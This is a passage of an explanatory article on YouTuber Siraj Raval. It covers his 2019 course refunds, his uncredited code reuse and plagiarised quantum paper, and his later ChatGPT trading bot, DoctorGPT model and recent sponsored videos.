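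Other students were happy with the course. One wrote in *How integrate into Siraj's 10 weeks course?*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, that it "turned out good" and had taught him how to assemble the parts needed to run a model on a website. He already used fast.ai's machine learning software and wanted only that last step. The student who wrote *Course Feedback* also knew the unlisted subjects and worried mainly about classmates who didn't. As with Raval's videos, people with some experience could fill the gaps themselves.

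Another forum user wondered whether the bad press came from a small, angry group. The course had at least 250 refunds among some 1,200 students, or about one in five, which is a large minority for any course.

### The refund policy

In *Course Feedback*, a student used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to check when the refund policy appeared. A copy of the site from 12 August had no policy, but a copy from 10 September had one that allowed refunds only within 14 days. The student concluded that Raval had added the policy after most or all of that window had closed.

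The two copies show only that the policy went up during those four weeks. As evidence for a late date, the student also cites an 8 September message on Discord (the chat service that replaced Slack) implying that there had been no policy at first. Anyone who bought the course before the policy existed had not agreed to it. Fourteen days was also too short to judge some of what Raval had promised, such as an introduction to a valuable contact of his at the end of the ten weeks.

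The satisfied student on the fast.ai forum remembered that everyone who wanted a refund "in the beginning" got one. That could be true of requests made before the policy appeared, but some later ones must still have been unpaid on 22 September, when Raval apologised on Twitter to "some unsatisfied students" and promised immediate refunds to those who had asked within 30 days of purchase. He wrote that he felt "pretty low" and knew it would take time to rebuild trust.

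Garisto, writing for Undark, called the course "effectively a scam" and cited The Register, although the passages Boykis quotes from The Register don't use the word "scam". *Course Feedback* says the course broke US warranty law, but gives Raval "the benefit of the doubt" and assumes he was new to selling courses. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter.

### Other people's code

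The dispute over the course drew attention to Raval's older habit of using other people's code. Sven Niederberger, a mechanical engineering student, told The Register that Raval had made a YouTube video using his code, which simulated landing a rocket with reinforcement learning. Many students also complained that Raval pasted code from other people's repositories into the course and assigned reading that was already free on blogs.

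Programmers routinely reuse each other's code, and open-source licences exist to allow it. A second user of the fast.ai forum, a professional programmer, said he worked much as Raval did, by searching GitHub for something that ran and then improving it. He thought copying mattered less in an app than in a course. A customer only needs the app to work, but a student who pays for a teacher's knowledge is misled if the code came from somebody else.

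Raval often named his sources, but in a place where few viewers would look. The European Network for Academic Integrity, which uses him as a case for discussion, says the credit was in small letters at the very bottom of his GitHub pages and that the videos named no authors. *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval*, a 2019 blog post by someone who works in machine learning, says he mentioned authors in the videos, but barely. It also criticizes him for putting the code into new repositories instead of "forking" the originals. A fork is a copy that GitHub automatically labels with a link to its source.

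In some cases Raval left out even the small-print credit. In a video apology that Garisto quotes, he read out a list of developers he had failed to credit. He said that he had only re-uploaded someone else's code, out of "just selfishness and ego". This was a fuller admission than his critics could reasonably expect, because he could have pointed to the credits he did give. Plagiarism Today reports that he also promised to change the practice, starting with his latest videos.

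### The Neural Qubit paper

On 11 October, nearly three weeks after his first apology, Raval answered viewers' questions in a live stream and mentioned his recent Neural Qubit paper, on quantum machine learning. Andrew Webb, a machine learning engineer at vTime, downloaded the paper and ran it through an online plagiarism checker. On 12 October he posted passages from it on Twitter beside their originals. Webb said that "huge chunks" came from a paper by Nathan Killoran, Seth Lloyd and co-authors.

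The source was almost certainly *Continuous-variable quantum neural networks* (Killoran, Bromley and colleagues, 2019), published in the journal Physical Review Research. It describes a general way to build neural networks on a quantum computer that stores information in continuous quantities, such as the strength of an electromagnetic field. Five of its six authors worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company in Toronto, and the sixth, Seth Lloyd, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Next Web also listed Texas A&M University among the institutions whose work Raval had copied. None of the six worked there, so he may have taken text from a second paper too.

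The journal received the manuscript in August 2018 and published it on 31 October 2019, after Webb's discovery, so Raval must have copied a version already in circulation. He posted his own paper on viXra, a site that publishes papers without peer review.

According to the blog *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval*, Raval changed "we" to "I" throughout the paper and "complex Hilbert spaces" to "complicated Hilbert spaces". A Hilbert space is the mathematical setting in which physicists describe quantum states, and "complex" means that it uses complex numbers, which are built from the square root of minus one. The word doesn't refer to difficulty, so "complicated Hilbert spaces" is meaningless.

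On 13 October, Raval admitted on Twitter that the paper was "partly plagiarized" and apologised. He said he had made the paper and a video about it in one week to keep to his schedule of two videos a week, and that he had hoped to inspire others to do research. He took the paper off his website and deleted the video. A workshop he was due to give at the European Space Agency did not go ahead.

According to Plagiarism Today, many people disliked the word "partly" and felt he was blaming his schedule. The site thought he had copied nearly all of the paper. He later apologised again, in a video about artificial intelligence for healthcare in Africa. *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval* said he was fishing for sympathy, and a popular comment under the video made fun of the combination.

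### Haste, deception or YouTube's rewards

Raval blamed haste for the paper. That is plausible as a partial explanation, since nobody can do original research in quantum computing and make a video about it in a week. Haste also explains much of what went wrong with the course, including the missing prerequisites, the lack of a refund policy at launch and a teacher who couldn't answer 1,200 people. *Course Feedback* describes Raval as testing the product on paying customers. *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval* takes a similar view of his whole career, concluding that he meant well but could not keep up and took shortcuts.

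But a person in a hurry could have made a video explaining the Killoran paper and credited it, which would have taken less work. Changing "we" to "I" presented six people's research as his own. Swapping "complex" for "complicated" only made the text look different, and whoever did it either didn't understand the sentence or didn't read it. These edits are the best evidence of deception. The same blog also reports some evidence against it, because Raval's abstract cited the paper he copied, which someone determined to hide a source would be unlikely to do.

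The evidence on the course is more mixed. Raval kept taking money after the 500th student, and students learned of it from each other. That is hard to explain as carelessness unless he left a sales page open and didn't check it, and even then he would have had to decide what to tell them. But he taught the course, some students valued it, and he refunded hundreds of others, all of which make a plain swindle less likely.

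Boykis puts more of the blame on the internet, citing YouTube's recommendations and the constant praise from beginners. She adds that he worked alone, with no colleague to warn him, and thinks he may have begun copying code to keep up as his audience grew. He had told Lex Fridman months earlier that he was afraid to publish less often, which partly supports her. But her account of when the copying began is doubtful. *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval* says that he was copying code before he was famous, and that a colleague from the 2017 Udacity course remembered him as careless about credit even then. YouTube's rewards also can't explain the extra 700 students, who paid him directly.

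Boykis concludes that there was "a little of all of the above". Haste explains the poor teaching, and YouTube helps to explain the haste, but neither explains why Raval presented other people's research as his own.

### Back to regular videos

Plagiarism Today predicted that Raval would "almost certainly, be fine", because he was primarily a celebrity and audiences move on. It advised him to go quiet for a while, but he hardly paused. *The Rise and Fall of Siraj Raval* reported that he released two videos soon after the scandal, one showing his students' projects and another, about developer tools, that again relied heavily on other people's work. The blogger conceded that Raval had probably finished and scheduled the second video before the scandal.

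There is little independent reporting on Raval from 2020 to 2022. His public work is easier to follow again from early 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had drawn wide public interest to artificial intelligence. He pinned a repository in his old format, "ChatGPT in 5 Minutes", to the top of his GitHub profile. He also pinned the code for a trading bot, a program that buys and sells shares automatically.

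The bot's video shows how he was teaching by then. In a transcript on Coconote, Raval begins by saying that he gave ChatGPT $2,000 to trade with. He asks the chatbot for ten ways to predict share prices, picks neural networks and runs the code it writes. The code fails, first because a piece of software is missing and then because it uses a file of price data that doesn't exist. Raval leaves these failures in and tells viewers that ChatGPT "clearly isn't a perfect coder". A beginner can learn more from seeing them than from a program that works the first time.

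He then searches GitHub and finds FinRL, a free library for financial reinforcement learning from the AI4Finance Foundation. Its example notebook, a document that mixes code with notes, does nearly all the remaining work. It trains a program in a simulated market and tests it on past prices. Raval adds a rule for when to buy and sell, and says he is "just randomly saying a number" for the threshold. FinRL's code did the trading and ChatGPT only gave him advice, so the opening line is wrong to credit ChatGPT.

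After 24 hours the bot had made four trades and, in his words, "1.62 profit". If he meant dollars, that is less than 0.1% of his stake. Four trades in a day can't show whether a strategy works. Ecosyste.ms' *ChatGPT_Trading_Bot* preserves a copy of the README that a user made in February 2023. The test it describes is not much better. It trains the program on 30 days of prices and then checks its predictions against the past 30 days. If those are the same days, a good score may only mean that the program has memorised them. The README warns people not to invest money they aren't willing to lose.

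Raval's explanations still had gaps. He chose a method called proximal policy optimisation, which improves a program's strategy in small steps so that no single update can ruin it. He wrongly told viewers that it finds "the average between two various maximal points".

Raval credited others better than he had in 2019, at least in this project. He names FinRL and its makers aloud in the video, and the README says FinRL's team first published the notebook. He wrongly credited the software library Stable Baselines to OpenAI, when other developers had built it from an OpenAI project. SourcePulse's *ChatGPT_Trading_Bot* shows that 973 GitHub users have bookmarked his repository and that he last changed it three years ago.

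He made at least one more trading video. Composer's *Top Tips To Create An AI Trading Bot From Siraj Raval* describes a tutorial in which he builds four strategies without writing code, using ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Composer's trading service. Composer praises the video, but this is advertising because the company makes money when people trade.

### DoctorGPT

Raval's most popular project of these years was the medical model DoctorGPT, which he published on 6 August 2023. It had about 3,800 bookmarks by the following May, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Doctor Dignity*. He started with the smallest version of Llama 2, Meta's free language model, and trained it further on medical conversations, then with automated feedback on its answers. The training took 24 hours on a rented computer, through a service that cost $10 a month. The model was small enough to run on a phone without an internet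 connection, which keeps a patient's questions private.

Raval opens the README by saying that the model "can pass the US Medical Licensing Exam", but gives no score. A forum post about the video, *DoctorGPT*, says that the model "(barely) passed". Raval also writes that it is available for iPhones, Android phones and the web, but further down he marks the headings for the Android and web versions "TODO", a programmer's note for unfinished work. In an earlier copy, *Doctor GPT*, only the web version had that label, so he corrected the Android heading but left the claim at the top. He last changed the code on 21 September 2023, less than seven weeks after publishing it.

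The credits are again at the very bottom and list five names without their contributions: "Meta, MedAlpaca, Apache, MLC Chat & OctoML". The README does mention Llama 2 at the start, however.

### What he does now

In August 2026 CreatorDB counted slightly less than one new video a week on Raval's channel, about half the rate he blamed for the Neural Qubit paper, so he has slowed down as he promised. The channel lost about 2,000 subscribers over the previous year, a tiny share of its total.

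Some of Raval's videos now have sponsors. CreatorDB lists five from June and July 2026, with sponsors including Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace, and Zapier, which sells automation software. In one project, Raval used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to design a product, and a manufacturer he found through Alibaba made it. In another, he made a film with AI tools for about $60 and entered it for a $2.5 million prize. These descriptions come from an AI-assisted part of CreatorDB's profile, so they are less reliable than its counts.

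He is also promoting, and perhaps selling, a course again. His Instagram account directs followers to a course on his website about OpenClaw, an agent made by the programmer Peter Steinberger. freeCodeCamp's YouTube video *OpenClaw full tutorial for beginners* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The tutorial includes lessons on isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, since a mistake could otherwise damage the user's files. CreatorDB is only guessing at what Raval's course covers, and gives neither a price nor refund terms.
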